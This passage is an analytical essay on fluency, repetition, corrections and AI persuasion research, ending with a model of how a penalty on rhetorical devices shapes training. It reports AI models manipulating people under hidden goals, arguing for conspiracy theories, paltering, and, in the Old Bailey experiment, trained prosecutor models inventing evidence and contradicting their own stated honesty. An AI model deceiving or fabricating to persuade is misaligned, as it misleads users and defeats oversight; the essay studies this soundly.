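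The pyramid argument fails when many people settle on the same mistake, as they do with popular myths. Millions of people repeat the false claim that vitamin C prevents colds. Reber and Unkelbach also make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, but they think that most of what people hear is true. *Judging Truth* likewise argues that relying on ease usually makes people more accurate for this reason. There is little direct evidence of how much of what people hear is true. Reber and Unkelbach cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professional database, which found errors in less than 2% of the information, but nobody seems to have checked a week of ordinary conversation in the same way.

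### Training people to distrust ease

If people trust claims that are easy to process because such claims have usually been true, they should stop doing so when such claims are usually false. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this by training people on statements whose truth they already knew. Some saw true statements such as "A day has 24 hours" in clear print and false ones such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold" in faint print. Others saw the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure claims. The first group more often believed those in clear print, and the second more often believed those in faint print.

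In another experiment, Unkelbach trained people with print contrast and tested them with repetition. Those who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood judged repeated statements less true than new ones. This suggests that people respond to ease of processing, whatever produces it. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that people who learned from colour contrast to associate ease with falsehood did not apply this to repeated statements. People were also slower to stop treating ease as a sign of truth when the training used repetition. Perhaps a lifetime of hearing true statements repeated forms a habit that is harder to undo than one based on the colour of print.

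Context also matters. Reber and Unkelbach point out that experienced readers of murder mysteries distrust the obvious suspect, and *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true. So the same heuristic can push a person towards belief or away from it, depending on what she has learned to expect. A rater can see that an AI system's answer repeats a sentence, but whether the repetition misleads anyone depends on whether the sentence is true and, to some extent, on what else the reader has heard.

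### Clear prose and spaced repetition

Besides making a claim feel true, clear writing helps readers understand it. A reader who has to work out how a sentence fits together has less attention left for what it means. Contracts are a good test of this, because lawyers have a professional interest in defending the way they write them. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023), in *Even lawyers do not like legalese*, gave American lawyers contract passages in legal language and in plain English. The lawyers understood and remembered the plain versions better, and thought them just as enforceable.

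Plain wording should also make mistakes easier to find. If a doctor says that most people with a positive result are healthy, the patient can ask how many that is. She can't easily question a sentence she doesn't understand. Many dishonest writers make their text hard to read for this reason, as when an insurer puts a policy's exclusions in dense small print.

Difficulty can even impress people. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant remarks about the brain to bad explanations of psychological findings made them more satisfying to readers without expertise. A rule against fluency would not prevent such padding and might encourage it.

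Teachers also repeat themselves, mainly so that students will remember. Repetition helps memory more when it is spaced out over time. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda et al., 2006) reviewed hundreds of experiments on the timing of study. People who studied the same material on separate occasions later recalled about 47% of it, compared with 37% for those who studied it all at once.

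The best gap between study sessions depends on how long the learner needs to remember the material. In a follow-up experiment in 2008, Cepeda and colleagues found that the best gap was roughly 20% to 40% of the delay when the test was a week away, but only 5% to 10% when it was a year away. A student with an exam next week would therefore do best to return to the material after about two days, and someone who wants to remember it in a year would do best to wait three to five weeks. The effect doesn't depend on the material being true, so a political party can also make its slogan easier to remember by spacing out the repetitions.

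Helpful and manipulative repetition differ in what people learn from them. A patient whose doctor explains at three visits how false alarms arise can use the explanation to question the next screening leaflet, even one from that doctor, while a voter who remembers a slogan has no explanation to use. But a rater can't distinguish these cases by counting repetitions, or by checking whether the message is a short sentence meant to be remembered, because teachers sometimes use those too.

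### Why corrections repeat the truth

Repetition is a problem for anyone correcting a false belief, because denying a claim usually means repeating it. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, recommends that writers first state the fact, then warn once that a myth is coming, explain why the myth misleads, and finally state the fact again.

A correction about vitamin C might begin with the fact that people who take it every day catch about as many colds as people who don't. Next would come the myth that vitamin C prevents colds, with an explanation of why it sounds right: the immune system does need the vitamin, though most people already get enough from food. The correction would end by repeating that taking the vitamin daily makes little difference to how many colds people catch, so that the reader sees the true claim twice and the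 myth only once.

The order makes sense because people can forget that a claim was false while the claim itself still feels familiar. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Begg and colleagues (1992), who told people that every statement in one voice, either a man's or a woman's, was true and every statement in the other was false. People later judged statements from the "false" voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Ian Skurnik and colleagues found that hearing several times that a claim was false helped older adults at first, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claim as true.

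Such results led to a fear that corrections would backfire by making myths more familiar. The 2020 handbook treats this as a much smaller risk than the 2011 edition did, because later experiments rarely found that a correction left people believing the myth more than before. *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky, 2017) found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. Readers may need to see the old belief next to the new information to notice the conflict.

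The order of myth and fact in a correction may not matter much either. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) compared corrections that began with the myth and corrections that began with the fact in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. They concluded that giving people the correct information mattered far more than how it was arranged.

Ye and colleagues also looked at studies that gave people some sign during the first exposure that a statement was false. On average, the illusory truth effect reversed in these studies, so repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones. Feedback given after people had seen all of the statements had the largest effect, while a simple label had almost none. Each comparison rests on only a few results, seven for the delayed feedback and five for the labels, and Ye and colleagues advise caution. The results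 still suggest that readers need more than a "disputed" tag to offset the effect of repetition.

Anyone who follows the handbook is trying to make a true claim more familiar, so that it is easier to believe and remember. Propagandists rely on the same mechanism, and the handbook recommends it openly. A strict rule against exploiting heuristics would forbid stating the fact a second time. The writer could still mention the myth, which is necessary to correct it, so the correction would state the falsehood as often as the truth.

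### Feeling that one has understood

Ease can mislead people about themselves as well as about the world. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The script was the same in both versions, but in one the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes, while in the other she slumped over her notes, looked away and spoke haltingly.

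Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much of the explanation, and they rated the instructor higher. The two groups did about equally well on the test. A similar 2018 study by Toftness and colleagues found that a fluent instructor raised students' confidence without improving their learning.

The students overestimated how much they had learned, which may lead a student to stop studying too early, but they formed no false beliefs about cats. Students learned no more from the halting instructor. If a university forbade its lecturers to speak smoothly, students might become less overconfident, but they would learn no more and would enjoy the course less.

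In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found that students felt they had learned more from the teaching format in which they learned less. The study compared two formats in introductory physics at Harvard. In one, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture and worked through sample problems. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then showed them the same solutions. The students swapped formats for a second topic, so every student experienced both.

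Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test when they had to try the problems, but they felt they had learned less, by about the same amount. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of learning and the effort of the problems as a sign of failure. Another possible explanation is that some students disliked working in groups.

The same mismatch appears when people study alone. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either read a passage repeatedly or read it once and then repeatedly try to recall it. After five minutes, the rereaders remembered 83% of the passage and the recall group 71%. After a week, the rereaders remembered 40% and the recall group 61%. The rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it. In experiments with flashcards, Nate Kornell (2009) found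 that spacing worked better than cramming for 90% of participants, although after the first session 72% thought cramming had worked better.

The kind of repetition that teaches best tends to feel harder at the time. A speaker who wanted only for listeners to feel that they understood would do better to repeat the point three times in a row.

### Hard-to-read type

If ease makes people careless, a little difficulty might make them think more carefully. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles that often prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among students who read the puzzles in ordinary print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small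 grey type.

Later research did not support the finding that hard-to-read type improves reasoning. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes it as difficult to replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 others, for a total of more than 7,000 participants, and found no benefit from hard-to-read type. The original result was probably a fluke of a small sample. A real effect would have offered a simple way to improve reasoning and supported the idea that fluency suppresses thought.

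Difficult print has also failed to improve memory, despite hopes that it would. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) combined 25 studies of learning from text and found that it made people take longer but made no real difference to what they remembered or could apply.

A ban on fluency would therefore not make readers think better. It might make them doubt a little more, but they would doubt true statements as much as false ones. If nine in ten statements in a text are true, lowering a reader's belief in each by the same amount moves her away from the truth nine times and towards it once. The Harvard students learned more because they had to attempt each problem before seeing the solution, and a teacher can ask for that in clear prose.

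## What changes people's minds in conversations with AI

The experiments on stories, frames and repetition mostly used fixed texts, but an AI system in a conversation can answer objections, change tactics and produce new material for as long as the person keeps replying. The evidence so far suggests that much of its influence comes from factual claims, which a test that looks for attempts to frighten or shame people would miss.

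### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, investment and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants began by answering a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how they would split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

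About a third of them then read "flip cards" that favoured one side, with no AI involved. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had the hidden goal of moving the person towards a particular answer. In one condition, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, it was given the goal without the cues and instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

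A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones;
- appeals to guilt;
- othering and maligning, which means setting up an out-group and attributing bad qualities to it;
- false promises;
- false urgency or scarcity;
- pressure to conform to a group;
- doubt about the person's environment, such as the news media or the people around them;
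- doubt about the person's own perception or memory.

This list does not include vivid examples, stories, frames or repetition. Several of the definitions depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, a rater who doesn't know how big a danger is can't tell whether the model exaggerated it.

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses from the cue-prompted model and 8.8% of those from the goal-only model. If every response within a condition had the same independent chance of containing a cue, someone who read five responses would have had an 84% chance of seeing at least one cue in the cue-prompted condition and a 37% chance in the goal-only condition. The instruction therefore made a large difference to what people read, but much less difference to what they came to believe.

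| Change in belief | Flip cards | Goal-only AI | Cue-prompted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

"Strengthened" means a person who was neutral or already on the AI's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Reversed" means a person who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

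In public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the flip cards did, and the small differences between the two versions were not statistically significant. The same was true of signing a petition. Donations did not differ significantly among the three groups.

The other two subjects are partial exceptions. In investment, the cue-prompted model strengthened the preferences of significantly more people than the goal-only model did, but reversed about as many. In health, the cue-prompted model did better than the goal-only model on both measures, and the goal-only model strengthened fewer preferences than the flip cards did.

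These exceptions could mean that the cues work when the subject is money or health. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked their detector, so nobody knows how many cues the other participants saw. In the health conversations, people also rated the goal-only model as less knowledgeable than the cue-prompted one (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5) and more repetitive. Perhaps the extra instructions gave the cue-prompted model more to say.

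The health flip cards contained made-up customer reviews, including one from somebody who was "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet. These cards changed more minds than the cards on policy or investment, which gave summarised arguments and analysts' views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing. If so, vivid testimonials, which their detector did not cover, may have been the most effective technique in the health experiments.

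Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and doubt about the environment were associated with more. These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because the model chose when to use each cue. It may have used guilt mostly when someone was already resisting, and guilt would then be associated with less change even if it helped a little. Measuring a cue's effect would require choosing at random which conversations contain it. The correlations were also not corrected for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

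The detector labeled 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts and lay raters also struggled with the difficult examples, agreeing no better than chance on a small sample.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similarly weak link between an AI's tactics and their effects. They had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and in some conditions gave the AI a hidden incentive. They applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception to the transcripts, and the results were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The one exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

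When Shen and colleagues instead used language models to predict each person's new belief, predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. So a transcript may contain signs of influence that lists of tactics don't capture. Part of the correlation probably came from information about each person's starting belief, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

Using manipulative cues frequently could be wrong even if they change nobody's mind, just as a friend's guilt trip could be wrong even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself. But a low count of these cues is poor evidence that a system has little influence.

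### Persuasion by volume of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of what persuades people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models received different instructions at random: to tell stories, to connect the issue to the person's moral values, to draw out the person's own views before arguing, to supply facts and evidence, or to be as persuasive as they could with no set strategy.

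Instructing the AI to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Instructing it to appeal to moral values or to encourage people to share their views was less effective than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims the models made. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

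The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is plausibly because a model producing more and more supporting facts runs out of good ones.

False claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, too, false claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

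Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI systems with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

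Slowing the AI made its messages shorter, which left less room for stories and reassurance as well as for facts. But people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as their ratings of how understood they felt. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who said they had relied on information.

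The same researchers had an AI and professional fundraisers each try to persuade people to donate to Save the Children, the charity in the experiment about Rokia. They instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. People also rated the AI as more emotionally moving than the fundraisers. The experiment didn't test an AI that told a story about one child, so it can't show that facts raise more money than such a story.

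The AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted them again, a median of ten months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why making more claims is more persuasive, but they offer three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating them.

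People may also be judging a case by the length of its list of facts, which would be a heuristic. It is often accurate, because true positions tend to have more evidence in their favour, but an AI system can produce a long list for almost any position. If people do rely on this heuristic, an AI that recites 37 facts is using a mental shortcut just as a doctor who tells Maria's story is. The bias-exploitation criterion would then count against giving people plenty of evidence. An experimenter could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts to a fixed set of arguments. If the added facts made the case more persuasive, people would probably be judging by length.

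Presentation still matters. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI advice for people checking facts and found that style mattered as much as content. The styles people liked best were not the most helpful. Even adversarial styles made people more accurate, apparently because they prompted people to look harder for mistakes.

A friendly style may not be especially persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget, and an AI gave all of them the same arguments against it. A warm tone or tailored explanations, each on its own, made the AI less persuasive, but using both together cancelled the loss. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive, even though a rater checking for flattery and false intimacy would have found the least to object to in it.

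### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

Some of the most encouraging results about AI persuasion come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and one as misleading.

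The follow-up *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated which part of the conversation changed people's minds. The effect persisted when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when it wrote half as much, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without factual evidence and arguments. Analysis of the AI's messages and participants' later comments also linked larger changes to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

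Halving the length made little difference, which is some evidence that people don't just count arguments. Whether the facts answer the person's own reasons may matter more. Disclosure may matter more in politics than it did here, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent on political issues reduced persuasion.

Conversations with AI can correct people's beliefs without making them better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations left people with no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

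AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories by arguing for them, so these results don't show that factual argument favours the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with permission to lie, had similar effects in both directions.

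In these experiments, factual-sounding argument therefore worked about as well for the false side as for the true side. Nearly all of the theories were false, so by the earlier formula this AI would have moved people towards the truth on average only if it had argued for the true side more than 53% of the time (13.6 ÷ 25.7).

GPT-4o's effects on belief became much less symmetric when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then lowered belief in the theory by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, which brings the threshold down to 29%. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it did not really try and often ended up arguing against it. It was also less persuasive when it did try.

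Even so, it could mislead people, although only about 6% of its claims for the conspiracies were clearly false. It picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply something untrue. This is known as paltering. It resembles what Anna does when she keeps facts about fetal development from Bob, except that Anna believes her conclusion.

Newer models varied widely. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, although only 41% of its claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

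In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but this kind of correction requires someone to know which claims are false.

### How an audit for biases would treat a good explanation

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. The accounts sometimes posed as trauma counsellors or as survivors of abuse. The moderators made the experiment public and then released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to look for eight biases in all 1,532 comments.

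They found the availability heuristic in 44% of the comments and representativeness in 41%. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype or a coherent story. In 40% of the comments, an easier question replaced a hard one. Overconfidence, confirmation bias, generalising from a few cases and reliance on emotion each appeared in 20% to 27%. Neglect of known base rates appeared in only 1%.

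These figures are hard to interpret. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the accounts' claims to authority with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum, but they had no such comparison for the biases. People who argue online may appeal to just as many. The audit also did not test whether comments that appealed to more biases changed more minds.

Its rules are more careful than a ban on rhetorical devices. An anecdote counts as generalising from a few cases only if it leads to a broad conclusion. Emotional language alongside a sound argument does not count, nor does arguing for only one side. A rater who followed these rules would leave much ordinary teaching unflagged.

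The doctor who tells Maria's story might still fail under the rule for the availability heuristic, which covers vivid cases that serve as implicit evidence of how common something is. The doctor tells the story partly to show that false alarms are common, and the rule makes no exception for typical cases. If the doctor also gives the figures, a rater could say the figures are the evidence and the story only illustrates them, but another rater could reasonably disagree.

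In one comment in the audit, an AI account replied to someone who had objected to the term "First Nations". It said that all nations change over time, and that nobody questions the legitimacy of modern France because it differs from Gaul. The audit labelled the reply as using representativeness, relying on emotion and replacing a hard question with an easier one. The analogy may be imperfect, but a history teacher could use it to explain what the term means.

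Suppose an AI system tries to convince the patient that a positive result nearly always means disease. It truthfully tells the patient that the test catches every case and is right about 95% of healthy people. It adds that a trial with 40,000 patients confirmed the result and that two medical societies recommend immediate treatment, and it makes twenty more similar claims, some of them invented. It never mentions how rare the disease is.

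The audit would record many appeals to outside authority, which it found in 75% of the real comments. It might well record no bias except base-rate neglect, and its rules exclude even that unless someone has given the base rate in the conversation. The patient probably wouldn't notice the inventions either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

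A check for persuasive devices could therefore pass this AI system and fail the doctor. Checking each claim would expose the invented trial, but the system could still mislead the patient without inventing anything, by using the two true figures about the test.

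## What a penalty on bias-exploiting devices rewards

A developer might still build such a check into training, as El-Sayed and colleagues suggest. A real detector would make mistakes, but suppose this one finds every story, frame, vivid example and repetition in an answer, and never reports one that isn't there. Any remaining failure must then come from the rule itself.

### A price on each device

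Let *a* be the probability that the overseer accepts an answer, and *d* the number of devices in it. The reward is

*R* = *a* − *λd*

where *λ* is the price of one device. Truth appears nowhere in this formula. It affects the reward only if it makes the overseer more likely to accept the answer.

Suppose the patient with the positive screening result asks an AI system what the result means, and the overseer is a rater with no medical training. The system can give four answers, with these invented chances of acceptance:

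- A vivid truth (0.75) explains that most people with this letter are healthy. It has three devices: Maria's story, the picture of the theatre, and a repetition of the main point at the end.
- A plain truth (0.40) reaches the same conclusion through percentages and Bayes' rule. It has no devices, and many raters can't follow it.
- A vivid falsehood (0.70) says that a positive result nearly always means disease. Its three devices are the story of the neighbour who died, a frightening frame and a repeated warning.
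- A selective falsehood (0.60) leads to the same false conclusion without any devices, by giving the two true figures about the test and leaving out how rare the disease is.

The rewards depend on the price as follows.

| Answer | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.04 | *λ* = 0.08 | *λ* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid truth | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Plain truth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vivid falsehood | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
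| Selective falsehood | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The vivid truth scores 0.05 higher than the vivid falsehood at every value of *λ*, because both are penalized for three devices. The penalty therefore doesn't separate the doctor from the con artist who uses the same methods. Once *λ* passes 0.05, the selective falsehood scores highest, and raising *λ* further doesn't change that. Above about 0.117, the plain truth overtakes the vivid truth but still scores 0.20 below the selective falsehood.

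Training rarely makes a system give only its highest-scoring answer. A common idealisation is that the trained system gives each answer with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *R*/*β*, where a larger *β* makes low-scoring answers more likely. If all four answers were equally likely before training and *β* is 0.1, the system tells the truth 55% of the time with no penalty and 19% of the time when *λ* is 0.12.

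A system could also drop its devices one at a time. Suppose Maria's story adds 0.20 to the chance of acceptance, the theatre 0.10 and the repetition 0.05. With a penalty of 0.08 per device, the system would drop the repetition and keep the other two, since each adds more than 0.08. A moderate penalty therefore removes the weakest devices first and leaves the ones that influence people most. The selective falsehood still scores higher at that penalty, by 0.60 to 0.54.

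These results depend on the invented numbers, specifically on how much each side loses without its devices. A strict penalty favours whichever side loses less, and here the truth loses 0.35 while the falsehood loses only 0.10. If all devices were symmetric, both sides would lose the same amount and the order would not change. The penalty does damage when devices help the truth more than the falsehood, which is likely when the truth is hard to follow and the falsehood is simple. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about any AI system with an incentive to persuade: it is sometimes easier to convince people of a simple lie than a complicated truth.

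A penalty on these devices can also favor honesty. A fraudulent investment offer may depend almost entirely on an invented deadline, while an honest offer loses little without one, so a penalty on deadlines would help the honest seller. The penalty does the most damage when the truth is hard to convey, and much less when it is easy. If raters accepted the plain truth 65% of the time, the selective falsehood would never win, however large the penalty, and the only harm would be some duller answers.

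### Who pays the penalty

The four examples show how the penalty affects answers to a single question. Across many questions, its effect also depends on how often honest answers contain devices. Suppose the figures from the earlier warning-sign example also hold for devices in an AI system's answers.

Of 1,000 answers, 50 are manipulative, and 40 of those contain a device. The other 950 are honest, and 570 of those contain a device. The perfect detector flags all 610 answers that contain one. Honest answers therefore receive about 93% of the penalties, and the ten manipulative answers without a device receive none.

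The penalty still favours honesty slightly. If each flagged answer loses *λ*, a manipulative answer loses 0.8*λ* on average and an honest one 0.6*λ*. With *λ* at 0.1, honest answers have an average advantage of 0.02. If the overseer likes manipulative answers slightly more, that could cancel the advantage.

Nobody knows the real percentages. Attempts to teach people to recognise manipulative techniques provide some indirect evidence, because such training should help people tell true from false only if the techniques are more common in falsehoods. The online game Bad News tries to teach this by having players spread misinformation using techniques such as emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. In *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), 150 Indian participants rated headlines before and after playing, and showed no improvement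 in telling true ones from false. In most of the earlier studies the paper reviews, players became more distrustful of headlines in general without getting better at telling them apart. This distrust can do more harm than good, because most people see more true news than false.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content. If they are right, the presence of the techniques covered in this training is some evidence that content is unreliable. But those techniques include impersonation and inventing conspiracies, which honest writers hardly ever do. Honest writers tell stories all the time, so the result is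 little evidence about what a penalty on stories would do.

### Training a prosecutor

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest experiment to a penalty of this kind. The study trained small language models to win a game based on 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor. It has a fixed list of the evidence and three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a second model, that the defendant is guilty. After each round the juror reports a probability of guilt. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

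At first Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor only for raising the juror's belief, apart from a small bonus for using the right format. With training, the average rise in the stubborn juror's belief grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 37 to 86 for one with 8 billion. The prosecutors also made up more claims, going from about one per game before training to more than six after 100 training steps. In one theft trial, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

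The game makes lying unusually effective, because the juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. An invented confession should therefore work as well as a real one. Human listeners are given no such instruction, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. The increase in fabrication still shows that a system can learn to lie when the reward depends only on belief, even though the prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented.

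Wei and colleagues then gave the prosecutor a list of 31 allowed and 11 forbidden strategies, and subtracted 0.3 from its reward for each forbidden strategy that a detector found in the game. Since belief runs from 0 to 1, a forbidden strategy was worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points.

After 200 steps, the average number of forbidden strategies had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. The reductions were greater, at 72.1% and 60.5%, for models that had first studied clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. (One language model both imposed the penalties and did the final count, so the prosecutors could have learned to fool it. That probably explains little of the fall, because human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 games, some of them by penalised models.)

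The penalised prosecutors gained less persuasiveness. Their effect on the juror's belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0%, or by 31.0% and 48.5% after they studied the clean examples. The same two models had improved by about 76% and 132% without the penalty and with a simpler prompt. Much of the persuasiveness they gave up came from fabrication, and losing that harms only the prosecution.

Under the belief-only reward, models soon went back to using the forbidden strategies even when their instructions listed them. In one game, the prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then relied in its argument on a letter it had invented.

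### Why distortion outlasted coercion

Seven of the forbidden strategies were coercive, such as making threats, posing as an official, misstating the burden of proof, or dictating what the juror should believe. The other four distorted the facts through false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises, and rumours. The penalty reduced both kinds, but it reduced coercion more.

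Wei and colleagues did not test why. The rewards alone don't seem to explain it, because dictating the juror's belief was among the strategies most strongly associated with persuasion, along with inventing and misrepresenting evidence. More plausibly, coercion is easier to edit out. A model can stop dictating beliefs by leaving out a sentence such as "I urge you to update your belief", but to stop inventing evidence it has to check every claim against the record and make its case with less evidence.

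The models were also poor at that checking. They became worse at recognising their own inventions as training on belief alone continued, and were worse still when asked mid-trial. But Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise inventions almost perfectly, without penalising inventions, and those models used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Failure to recognise inventions therefore can't fully explain why the models used these strategies.

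The form of the penalty may have contributed. It was the same for one invented claim as for six, so cutting inventions from six to one didn't reduce it. This alone wouldn't explain the difference from coercion, since the penalty for dictating the juror's belief was also the same whether a prosecutor did it once or several times. It could matter more for invention if models tend to invent many claims in a game and give them up gradually.

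If coercion fell faster because it lies mostly in the wording, a penalty on bias-exploiting devices should also change wording more than content. A system can avoid the penalty by removing a story or a frightening phrase while leaving the misleading content as it was.

But the experiment did not test a full ban on bias-exploiting devices. The 31 allowed strategies include framing, priming, anchoring, storytelling, scarcity and time pressure, even though false urgency is one of the eight manipulative cues on Google DeepMind's list. A prosecutor could therefore use most of the devices that count as manipulation under the bias-exploitation criterion without being penalised. Anchoring, which means giving people an early figure or fact that pulls their later judgements towards it, was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. A wider ban would probably have reduced persuasion further,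 but these results don't show whether it would also have increased distortion.

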